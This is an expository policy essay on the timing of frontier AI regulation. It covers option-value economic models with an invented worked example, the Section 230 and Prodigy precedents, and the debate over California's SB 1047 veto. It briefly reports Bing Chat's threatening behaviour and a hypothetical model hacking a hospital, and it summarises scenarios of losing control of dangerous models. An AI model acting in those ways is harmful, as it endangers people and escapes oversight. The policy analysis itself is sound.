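| Basic case: 2 per cent of the pollution disappears each year | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Only 1 per cent disappears each year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| The government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 per ton, not $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

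In the last case, surprisingly, a worse possible outcome makes waiting *more* attractive. Pindyck explains that if the harm turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy in ten years anyway. Making the bad outcome worse therefore doesn't affect the comparison. But the good outcome has to improve to keep the average at $20, and if it occurs, the government would regret an early policy more.

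This reasoning works only if the government can still act in ten years, which Collingridge doubted. Pindyck's general conclusion, that more uncertainty means more delay, also depends on the harm from waiting building up gradually. In his models, a short delay adds only a little more pollution, while adopting the policy permanently commits society to its costs. The reverse can be true of frontier AI, since a developer can publish a dangerous model's weights in a day, while a legislature can repeal a reporting duty the year after passing it.

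Governments can also adopt part of a policy. When Pindyck let the government choose how much pollution to cut, waiting was better if the first ton cost $4,000 to eliminate, but an immediate partial cut was better if it cost $1,000. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some standard results about option value need modifying when the choice isn't all or nothing.

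### A worked example for an AI law

Invented numbers can show how the two irreversibilities affect an AI law. Suppose a risk from frontier AI is serious with probability 0.2 and otherwise harmless. A law costs 10 in each period and prevents all the harm. Without it, a serious risk costs 20 in period one and 100 in period two. After period one, everyone learns whether the risk is serious. Let *q* be the chance that legislators can still pass the law then, and *r* the chance that they repeal the law if it proves unnecessary.

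Acting now costs 10 in period one. In period two, it costs another 10 if the risk is serious, which adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected cost. If the risk is harmless, it costs another 10 only if legislators fail to repeal the law, which adds 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *r*) = 8(1 − *r*). The total expected cost is 12 + 8(1 − *r*).

If they wait, the expected harm in period one is 0.2 × 20 = 4. In period two, a serious risk costs 10 if they manage to pass the law and 100 if they don't. This adds 0.2 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)], or 20 − 18*q*, for a total of 24 − 18*q*.

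Acting now is therefore cheaper if

*q* < (4 + 8*r*)/18.

| Chance of repealing a needless law (*r*) | Expected cost of acting now | Act now if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.67 |

If legislators can never repeal the law, they should pass it early only if they are very unlikely to get another chance. If they can always repeal it, they should act early even if they have a 60 per cent chance of being able to act later. So people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about when to legislate, because they differ on how likely legislators are to be able to repeal the law or pass it later.

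Past cases suggest that both chances vary a lot. Congress narrowed its 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives in 1996 but has never repealed it, which suggests a low *r*, while President Trump could revoke President Biden's executive order on AI at once. Legislators can raise *r* with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. *q* is higher when an agency already has the powers it needs, as the Commerce Department did with Nvidia's chips, than when a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

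Legislators can also try to raise *q*. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of being able to pass the law later, so waiting costs 15. For a cost of 2, they could impose a reporting duty now that raises the chance to 90 per cent, perhaps because an agency would already have staff and a list of developers. The total cost would be 2 + 24 − (18 × 0.9) = 9.8. This is lower than the cost of waiting without the duty. It is also lower than the cost of passing the full law now, even if they could be certain of repealing it when it wasn't needed.

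The duty would be worth its cost if it raised *q* by more than about 0.11. Nobody has measured how much a real reporting duty raises the chance of later legislation, and a duty might even lower that chance if legislators decided they had dealt with the problem. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. The example supports the general idea, but each measure's effect still has to be large enough to justify its cost.

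### If waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that everyone learns the truth after period one. If nobody learns anything, the risk in period two is still serious with probability 0.2, and the expected harm without a law is 20. Legislators would then want the law, since it costs only 10. If they had already passed it, they would keep it, so acting now costs 20 however easy the law is to repeal. If they had waited, they would try to pass it, and waiting would cost 4 + 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*) in total, or 24 − 10*q*.

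When *q* is 0.5, the cost of waiting rises from 15 to 19, which eliminates the quasi-option value of 4. Waiting is still slightly cheaper than acting, but only because the law would cost 10 in period one and prevent an expected harm of 4. Legislators who delayed for this reason would be doing so to save money rather than to wait for evidence.

Acting now is better in this version if *q* is below 0.4, whatever *r* is. For a law that nobody can repeal, the cut-off has risen from 0.22, which strengthens the case for acting early. The case is weaker for a law that is always repealed when it isn't needed, because the cut-off has fallen from 0.67. Learning helps legislators only if they can then pass or repeal a law.

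It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who recommends waiting for evidence what evidence they expect and when. Research may also go out of date before legislators can use it, as Hong and colleagues' biology trial partly did.

### Slow adoption or learning through use

The best-known economic model of AI regulation, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), supports delaying adoption of the technology rather than delaying the law. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually leads to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

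In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology is flawed. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to include less extreme harms. If the technology is flawed, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage in each is between one and five times the sector's output.

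People in the model learn by living through years without a disaster. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and 3 per cent after 40. As this probability falls, switching becomes worthwhile for more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector under the best plan.

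If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take *longer*, almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging. It also means people lose less by waiting, because the benefits they postpone grow almost as fast as they discount them. Acemoglu and Lensman found that sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits should instead adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

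Companies left to themselves would switch to the new technology too early because they ignore some of the damage to others. Sectors might also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A tax tailored to each sector would correct both problems, but a single tax rate couldn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors and allowing it in the others.

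The 40-year figure depends heavily on the chosen numbers. In the example, the two technologies start equally good, so at first there is nothing to gain from switching. With the numbers for the slower-growing technology, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years. They say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the real values, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The model is about how quickly the economy should use AI, so it doesn't cover whether a developer should have to publish a safety framework.

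Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people would learn about harms just as fast if nobody used the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people use AI.

In Gans's model, if everyone uses AI, they learn for certain whether it is harmful. Suppose this full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 0.3 probability that AI is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period. The expected result in period one is 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2. People then stop using AI if it is harmful and otherwise gain 1 in period two, which adds 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The expected total is 0.5, so it is better to accept the expected loss in period one to learn whether AI is harmful.

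The result changes if nobody can stop using AI once they have started. With a probability of 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, full adoption in period one has an expected value of 0.4, compared with about 0.47 for adoption by two thirds of users. Partial adoption is better because it reveals many of the harms while leaving fewer people stuck with them. Gans found that some early use can be worthwhile even when the expected harm slightly exceeds the benefit. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate essay for the general public, he recommended small experiments instead of a pause.

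For frontier AI, the right economic model probably depends on the harm. Microsoft discovered Bing Chat's threatening behaviour only after people started using it, as Gans would expect. Hong and colleagues studied whether AI helps novices grow viruses without anyone making a dangerous one, which is closer to lab learning. Learning by doing is a poor way to discover whether an AI system can help someone start a pandemic, because we might find out only after one had started.

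*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) combines the two approaches. In its model, a regulator decides whether a developer can release an algorithm immediately or must first test it under controlled conditions. The regulator then uses any test results to decide whether the developer should release or withdraw the algorithm. They found that this achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

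Of the economic models of AI, this one is closest to a licensing system, and it gives good theoretical support for testing before release. But the policy depends on tests that reduce the uncertainty, and in practice existing tests can overstate a danger or miss it entirely.

### Over-regulation in a race

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models competition between AI companies, which the models of adoption leave out. Two companies race to develop a valuable new capability. A company that skips safety precautions works faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. Governments require each company to hire a private regulator, which can invest in good methods of detecting unsafe work or save money by using poor ones. Companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies are most profitable.

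In the model, regulation is excessive when the risk is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time. Suppose careless companies work 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so valuable that the cost of precautions hardly matters. If carelessness carries more than a 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent, chance of disaster, the companies are better off as a group when they are all careful. But without regulation, competition keeps them careless until the chance reaches 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 per cent. Regulation helps when the chance is between these two figures. Below 33 per cent, it slows companies down for no overall gain. If careless companies worked three times as fast, the lower limit would rise to 67 per cent.

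Bova and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma because a government has to set the rules before it knows either the risk or the time saved. They found that catching more careless companies isn't always better, because it can also deter risks worth taking. In one set of results, the best detection rate was around 60 per cent.

These percentages shouldn't be taken as a guide to acceptable risk, because the calculation of what is best for society includes only the companies' gains and losses. It leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a disaster. Few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe so that an AI company could finish sooner. Bova and colleagues recognise this problem and would accept more over-regulation when the harm to outsiders is large.

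The model's result about incentives is more useful for legislators. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model. Companies behave well when they see that a regulator has good methods, so the regulator catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in those methods. The companies then become careless again. It works better to pay regulators routinely and take the money back if they miss something they should have caught. The government must then be able to discover what the regulators missed, so it can't hand over the whole job.

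### Objections to the models

All these models need probabilities, which Collingridge thought nobody could give for a new technology. In the worked example, suppose that *q* and *r* are both 0.5. With a 20 per cent chance that the risk is serious, waiting costs 15 and acting costs 16. With a 22 per cent chance, waiting costs 16.5 and acting costs 16.1, so acting becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate the danger of frontier AI precisely enough to tell 20 per cent from 22 per cent.

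A model can still help if one option is best across a wide range of probabilities. With the same values, the reporting duty is the cheapest of the three options whenever the chance of a serious risk is between about 6 and 38 per cent. People with very different estimates of that chance could therefore agree on the duty, provided they accepted that it would raise *q* to 0.9. Finding this range is a better use of the example than calculating a single answer. It doesn't fully answer Collingridge, though, because legislators would still have to list the possible outcomes.

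The result can change when the risk is catastrophic. If a serious risk would cost 1,000 in period two instead of 100, the reporting duty would cost 27.8 on average, because there would still be a 10 per cent chance that legislators couldn't pass the law in time. Passing the full law now would still cost 16, and it becomes the better choice once a serious risk would cost more than 410. It is unclear what number to use for human extinction, and a large enough number can justify almost any precaution against even a tiny risk.

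Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people care only about the average outcome, but they point to work by the economist Charles Jones in which the best policy depends crucially on how much people dislike risk. Like their model, the worked example ignores this dislike, so it probably understates the case for preventing a catastrophe. It also sets the loss from a law at 10 in each period, but the loss could be far higher if the law delayed an important medical discovery.

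The last difficulty is that what legislators learn depends on whether they pass the law. In the worked example, they discover the truth after period one either way. But a law that prevents all harm removes the most obvious evidence that it was needed. If nothing goes wrong, supporters can credit the law, while opponents can say there was never any danger. Legislators might then never repeal a needless law, even if they had the votes.

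Legislators who wait may also fail to learn the truth, since companies choose what to disclose. Suppose that without a reporting duty, legislators have only a one in four chance of learning the truth after period one. With *q* at 0.5, waiting then costs 18 instead of 15. If the duty guaranteed that they learned the truth and also raised *q* to 0.9, it would still cost 9.8, so its advantage over waiting would grow from 5.2 to 8.2. This example quantifies much the same argument that Casper and colleagues make for process rules.

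## The early internet and Section 230 as a precedent

In the economic models, the best time to act depends partly on how easily legislators can pass a law later or repeal one that turns out to be wrong. People arguing about AI often look to the 1990s, when the US government regulated the internet lightly and Congress protected online services from many lawsuits. Some credit this approach with the internet's growth, while others blame it for the harms of social media.

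### Prodigy and the penalty for screening

Prodigy was an online service with at least two million subscribers, who could post messages on its bulletin boards. When posts on its financial board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Under American libel law, a newspaper is responsible for the statements it publishes, while a bookshop is responsible for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know its contents. In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, another early online service, like a bookshop because it had little control over what appeared on its service.

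Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its Board Leaders could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, decided that this made Prodigy a publisher. Prodigy therefore faced more liability than CompuServe because it had tried to keep harmful messages off its boards.

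Prodigy had objected that its subscribers posted 60,000 messages a day, too many for staff to check. It also argued that the court shouldn't settle a question so important to a developing medium without a full record of the facts. The judge doubted that his ruling would make services stop screening, since customers might pay enough for a family service to cover the extra risk. He added that Congress might soon override the ruling.

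### Section 230 and *Zeran*

Congress did so less than nine months later, in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a report by the body that does research for Congress, legislators specifically wanted to overrule the Prodigy decision. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, has two main protections:

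- Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.
- Nobody can win damages from a service for removing, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable.

Under Section 230, if someone posts a lie about a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but not the forum. If the forum deletes the post, its author generally can't sue over the deletion. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, among other things, and it doesn't protect a service from liability for content it helped to create.

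The first protection is broad largely because of a later case. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. AOL promised to remove the advertisement, but similar ones followed, and within five days Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

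Zeran sued AOL for failing to remove the posts promptly and to screen for new ones after he complained. He argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL like a newspaper, but still let them treat it like a bookshop that had been warned about something it sold. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), holding that the law barred any suit over a publisher's usual decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter something. Most other appeals courts adopted this reasoning, though the Congressional Research Service sees signs of a retreat from it in some recent cases.

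FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objects that the court found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening. The objection has some merit, because AOL had the same protection whether it helped Zeran or ignored him. The table compares the two rules with a hypothetical third one.

| Rule | A service that screens messages | A service that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| *Prodigy* | Liable as a publisher | Liable only if it knows or should know about the message |
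| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Not liable | Not liable, even after a warning |
| Protection only for services that screen | Not liable | May be liable |

The third rule would also have removed the penalty for screening, and it would have given services that didn't screen a reason to start. But courts would have had to decide how much screening was enough, which might have been expensive for a small forum.

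Congress also found that online services already gave users a great deal of control over what they saw and could give them even more as the technology developed. Social media companies later built systems that choose much of what people see. In 2019 a federal appeals judge wrote that courts were applying the immunity to activities "undreamt of in 1996", and suggested that Congress might need to reconsider it.

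### The framework of 1997

In 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore wanted the federal government to build high-capacity networks and then hand them to private companies, as Simon recounts in the *Wilson Quarterly*. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published on July 1, 1997, instead called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions.

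President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). His adviser Ira Magaziner, who directed the project, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm newsletter article *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). This is forbearance, a government's deliberate decision not to regulate an industry for now.

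The Clinton White House gave two reasons for limiting internet regulation that are familiar from the debate over AI. First, it expected rules, especially those about a particular technology, to be out of date by the time governments enacted them, which is known as the pacing problem. Second, it worried that regulation could become entrenched, much as Collingridge argued that technologies do. It wanted countries to agree not to put tariffs on internet trade before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It was less worried about online companies becoming entrenched.

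Officials knew little about how large the industry would become. They thought internet commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. The *Zeran* court put the number of internet users worldwide at about 40 million.

The framework did leave room for government action. It supported stronger copyright treaties and action against fraud, and it encouraged encryption systems that would let authorities recover the keys. It said agencies should monitor experiments with electronic payments case by case, and that the government might eventually need to protect consumers.

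On privacy, the administration preferred self-regulation but said it would reconsider if companies failed to protect people's data. It didn't set a deadline or explain what would count as failure. Congress passed a privacy law for young children in 1998, but two decades later it had not passed a general one for adults.

### Forbearance, immunity and inaction

People who cite the early internet often conflate forbearance, immunity and preemption, which have different effects. Forbearance leaves existing law in place. Under the 1997 framework, the victim of an online fraud could still go to court, and Congress could still pass a new law the next year. Immunity blocks claims that people could otherwise bring under existing law. Without Section 230, Zeran could have asked a court to apply the bookshop rule to AOL. Section 230 also preempts conflicting state laws, so his state legislature couldn't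 have restored his claim.

Congress could have narrowed Section 230's immunity at any time after 1996. Its failure to do so might mean legislators liked the law, couldn't agree on a better one, or gave in to companies that depended on it.

An immunity can also make the information problem worse. When a lawsuit goes ahead, the company may have to hand over documents and its staff may have to testify, so the public can learn what the company knew. The Congressional Research Service cites a study by David Ardia of federal decisions involving Section 230 up to September 2009. Almost all the decisions that survived appeal were made before trial, when a company asked the judge to dismiss the case or one side asked for judgment without a trial. A dismissal normally ends a case before the company has to reveal much.

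### The case that it worked

Supporters of the light approach can point to the companies that grew under it. Courts have applied Section 230 to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, which all carry far more material than their staff could read. If Prodigy couldn't check 60,000 messages a day, a service with a thousand times as many could hardly have accepted a newspaper's liability for each one. It might have stopped hosting public messages or, like CompuServe, hosted them without screening.

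Thierer argues more generally for patience in his 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front. He says that people keep adapting to new technologies and "muddle through", and that critics who call for early control rarely explain what the controls would be. The 1997 framework fits this view because it left customers, companies and courts to work out many problems as they arose.

But growth is weak evidence for the immunity in particular. Congress found in 1996 that the internet had already flourished with little regulation, before Section 230 existed. Companies then benefited from the immunity, the administration's forbearance and, from 1998, a temporary ban on taxing internet access, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. Growth also doesn't measure the harm to people like Zeran, who had no claim against the only company that could have stopped the posts.

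The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. The Prodigy ruling gave services a reason not to screen content, and Congress quickly removed that reason. It could have done this without protecting services that ignored complaints, so the success of that change doesn't show that courts were right to protect those services too.

### The case that it shows the power problem

Congress has amended Section 230 only twice. In 1998 it required services to tell customers about parental controls. In 2018 it passed FOSTA, which allows certain lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution. This was the first time Congress had narrowed the immunity, 22 years after passing the original law.

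Legislators proposed dozens of further amendments in the three Congresses from 2019, but none had become law by February 2024, according to a shorter Congressional Research Service paper, also called *Section 230* (2024). An edition of Title 47 of the U.S. Code from the 2025–26 Congress still has the 1996 wording of the first protection.

The same paper suggests another explanation for what looks like the power problem. Some bills would have made services remove more harmful material, while others would have made them remove less. Suppose 40 of 100 senators want more removal, 35 want less and 25 like the current law. Three quarters of them want a change, but a bill requiring more removal loses 60 to 40 and a bill requiring less loses 65 to 35. The law could survive this way without any lobbying.

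FOSTA is also evidence that Congress could still change the immunity. Legislators agreed on a specific harm and wrote an exception for it, which they applied even to conduct from before 2018. Critics of Section 230 are right that correction was slow, but the number of amendments doesn't show that companies prevented it.

Section 230 was an early law. Congress wrote it when the industry was young, a court interpreted it broadly the next year, and both the law and that interpretation lasted for decades. It is therefore stronger evidence that early laws can become entrenched than that waiting makes control harder. In the worked example from the economic models, it suggests a low *r*, the chance of repealing a law that turns out to be wrong. The lack of a privacy law is a better example of a low *q*, the chance of passing a law later, because the government did wait in that case.

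### How lawmakers have used it for AI

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified about AI before a Senate subcommittee. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) listed "social media regrets" first among the hearing's themes. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said Congress had failed to act on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he blamed that failure for online predators and for toxic content that exploits children.

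Blumenthal repeated the argument against waiting at two later hearings that year. At one, he said the mistake was "to delay and disregard the danger", according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. At the other, he predicted that AI, once out of control, would be even harder to contain than social media, as his office reported in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

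The bill that he and Josh Hawley introduced on June 14, 2023 dealt with the immunity instead. According to the National Law Review, it would have removed most Section 230 protection against claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. People could then have sued under existing law, though they would still have had to prove their case. The bill wouldn't have required developers to test models or publish frameworks.

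Two months earlier, the technology policy think tank ITIF had drawn the opposite lesson. Its *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) asked Congress to extend the immunity to AI-generated content, arguing that a wave of lawsuits would otherwise stifle innovation and harm consumers. Congress had done neither by February 2024.

The next dispute was about who may regulate AI. A provision in the 2025 budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill would have banned state AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn forced a vote on the provision, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump tried a different method, an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose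 AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled.

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation would have gone further than either policy of the 1990s. The Clinton framework urged states not to tax internet commerce but couldn't stop them, and Section 230 overrides state laws only where they conflict with it. The ban would have stopped states from responding even to harms discovered after it passed. Because the Senate rejected it, California, New York and Illinois could continue to legislate on frontier AI.

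*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo accused Congress of waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. He was only partly right, because although Congress had passed no comparable law, it had left the states free to act first. Some federal bills would now take away part of that freedom.

### Whose speech is it?

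Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people say, while a chatbot writes its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* adds that many legal experts agree with him.

Whether Section 230 protects generative AI may depend on the product. Many courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a man who sued Google because a search result wrongly suggested that he had been involved in an indecency case. Google was immune because it had only shortened and reformatted other people's text. Another company lost its protection because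 it had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, which it then sold.

An AI summary can fall between these cases. One plaintiff complained that Microsoft's Bing search engine had combined facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Other people had supplied the facts, but the false combination was new. No court had decided by the end of 2023 whether Section 230 covers such output, and the question was still open in January 2026, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

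Section 230 matters less for the most serious risks from frontier AI. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, the victims' complaint would be mainly about the break-in, not about anything someone had published. The state safety laws don't depend on liability for speech either. California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, regardless of what the model has said to users.

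The Prodigy ruling is more relevant than Section 230's immunity to anyone who wants to turn voluntary safety practices into law. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it gives some help with making a weapon, and publishes the result. If someone later misuses the model, the victims' lawyers could use the result to argue that the developer knew about the danger. A competitor that never ran the test might be safer in court, as CompuServe was.

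A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to test, so that none gains by staying ignorant. Developers might still make vaguer promises if they risk a fine for breaking precise ones. A legislature could also protect developers from liability if they take reasonable precautions. The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. The article also mentions a prediction that AI will eventually need a new kind of immunity. The experience with *Zeran* is a reason to make any such protection conditional from the start, because Congress may take decades to add the condition later.

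### Harms and companies of a different size

Most of the harms in the Section 230 cases happen to people one at a time. Victims can describe them, journalists can investigate, and legislators can watch the cases accumulate before they write an exception. Learning this way is slow and often cruel, but society survives the mistakes. It may not survive mistakes about catastrophic risks, a limit that also applies to Gans's learning by doing, so the internet precedent is more useful for AI defamation or bad advice.

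Section 230 also covers more parties than the three state AI laws, including large services, small websites, libraries, employers and individual users. Many of them couldn't afford to check every message or fight every lawsuit, which is a good argument for a simple rule that ends weak cases early. That argument hardly applies to the state AI laws, which spare smaller developers most of their duties.

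The contrast isn't perfect, since Prodigy and AOL were large services for their time, and many small companies now build products on other developers' models. A small company that adapts a model for dentists can complain, much as a small forum could in 1996, that it can't inspect everything that passes through its service and that one lawsuit could ruin it. A frontier developer is better placed to find a dangerous ability, because it trains the model and can test it before anyone else uses it.

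## The timing arguments in the veto of California's SB 1047

In late August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made frontier AI developers legally responsible for finding and controlling dangerous abilities in their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Opponents called the bill premature, while supporters said the state would regret waiting. But many of the objections were about the bill's design, which a legislature can fix without waiting.

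### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

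A developer would have had to:

- before training a model, protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut down every copy under its control, and publish a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework;
- before releasing the model, assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards;
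- hold the model back if it still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- review the protocol every year and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance;
- hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2026;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill set no separate start date for most of these duties, so they would have applied from January 1, 2025, when California laws passed in 2024 normally took effect.

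Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or for an order to stop a violation.

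Much of the bill came from existing practice. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, said it would codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. However, the Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks were intolerable, while under SB 1047 a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable even if the company disagreed.

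### Newsom's arguments

Newsom (2024) gave several reasons in his veto message, and most of them were not about timing.

| Newsom's argument | Timing or design? | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger | Design | Only if someone finds a better measure |
| The bill ignores where and how people use a system | Design | No |
| A young technology needs adaptable rules | Both | Not if officials can update the law |
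| Rules should follow empirical analysis of where AI is heading | Timing | Yes, if someone does the analysis |
| The state can't afford to wait for a major catastrophe | Timing | No, this is a reason to act early |

Newsom warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that compute thresholds can miss dangerous models, but that is a reason to cover more models or choose a better test. The veto instead left models of all sizes without the bill's safeguards.

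Newsom also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These questions matter for a model that screens job applicants or helps run a power station. They are less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, since a person who wants help with a virus might ask an ordinary chatbot at home.

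The demand for evidence is the clearest timing argument in Newsom's veto message. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and to risk analyses by his own agencies, so he expected to learn something. However, he didn't say what finding would be enough or when he expected it, so it is difficult to tell when the state has waited long enough.

Newsom vetoed the bill but still wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and he thought California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. He asked a group of experts to help develop workable rules. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

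### Ball's case for waiting

Others made the timing argument more directly. Eight of California's members of Congress called the bill premature and criticised its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", according to a Los Angeles Times (2024) editorial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the bill's requirements premature. But neither explained in much detail why the state would still have time to act later.

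Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, did so in the summer of 2024. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that SB 1047 didn't apply to any model then available to the public. He thought legislators should wait for clearer evidence, which would help them write a better bill and might also prompt the federal government to act. In his view, waiting would be a serious mistake only if three things were all true:

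1. Models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models properly.
3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three, since a model that becomes able to help with cyberattacks might suddenly put very valuable targets at risk. He was more sceptical that anyone would lose control, and he considered four ways it could happen:

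- A developer could publish the most advanced model's weights from the start. Ball thought that a company able to spend billions of dollars on a model would have to be fanatical to publish one it knew to be catastrophic.
- A developer could keep the weights private but control the model poorly. Ball replied that developers can watch for suspicious use and cut off the user.
- A developer of open models could catch up with a dangerous closed model and publish its own. Ball noted that Meta had tested its Llama 3.1 model for dangerous abilities and had described the tests in detail.
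- A hostile government or group could build a dangerous model itself. Ball thought this was possible but that a Californian law could hardly prevent it.

He found indifference the least plausible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had taken control of much of daily life within weeks, and the federal government could seize every frontier developer's computers under the Defense Production Act, an emergency powers law. California had also nearly enacted SB 1047 without the evidence he was asking for.

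The argument is useful because it makes clear what someone has to believe to reject it. If all three conditions are necessary, the case for acting early fails if any one is false. But Ball made the condition about governments too strict, because a government that isn't indifferent can still be slow and act too late. SB 1047's audits would have started 16 months after the bill passed, near the end of the period Ball had in mind, though most of its other duties would have started within about four months.

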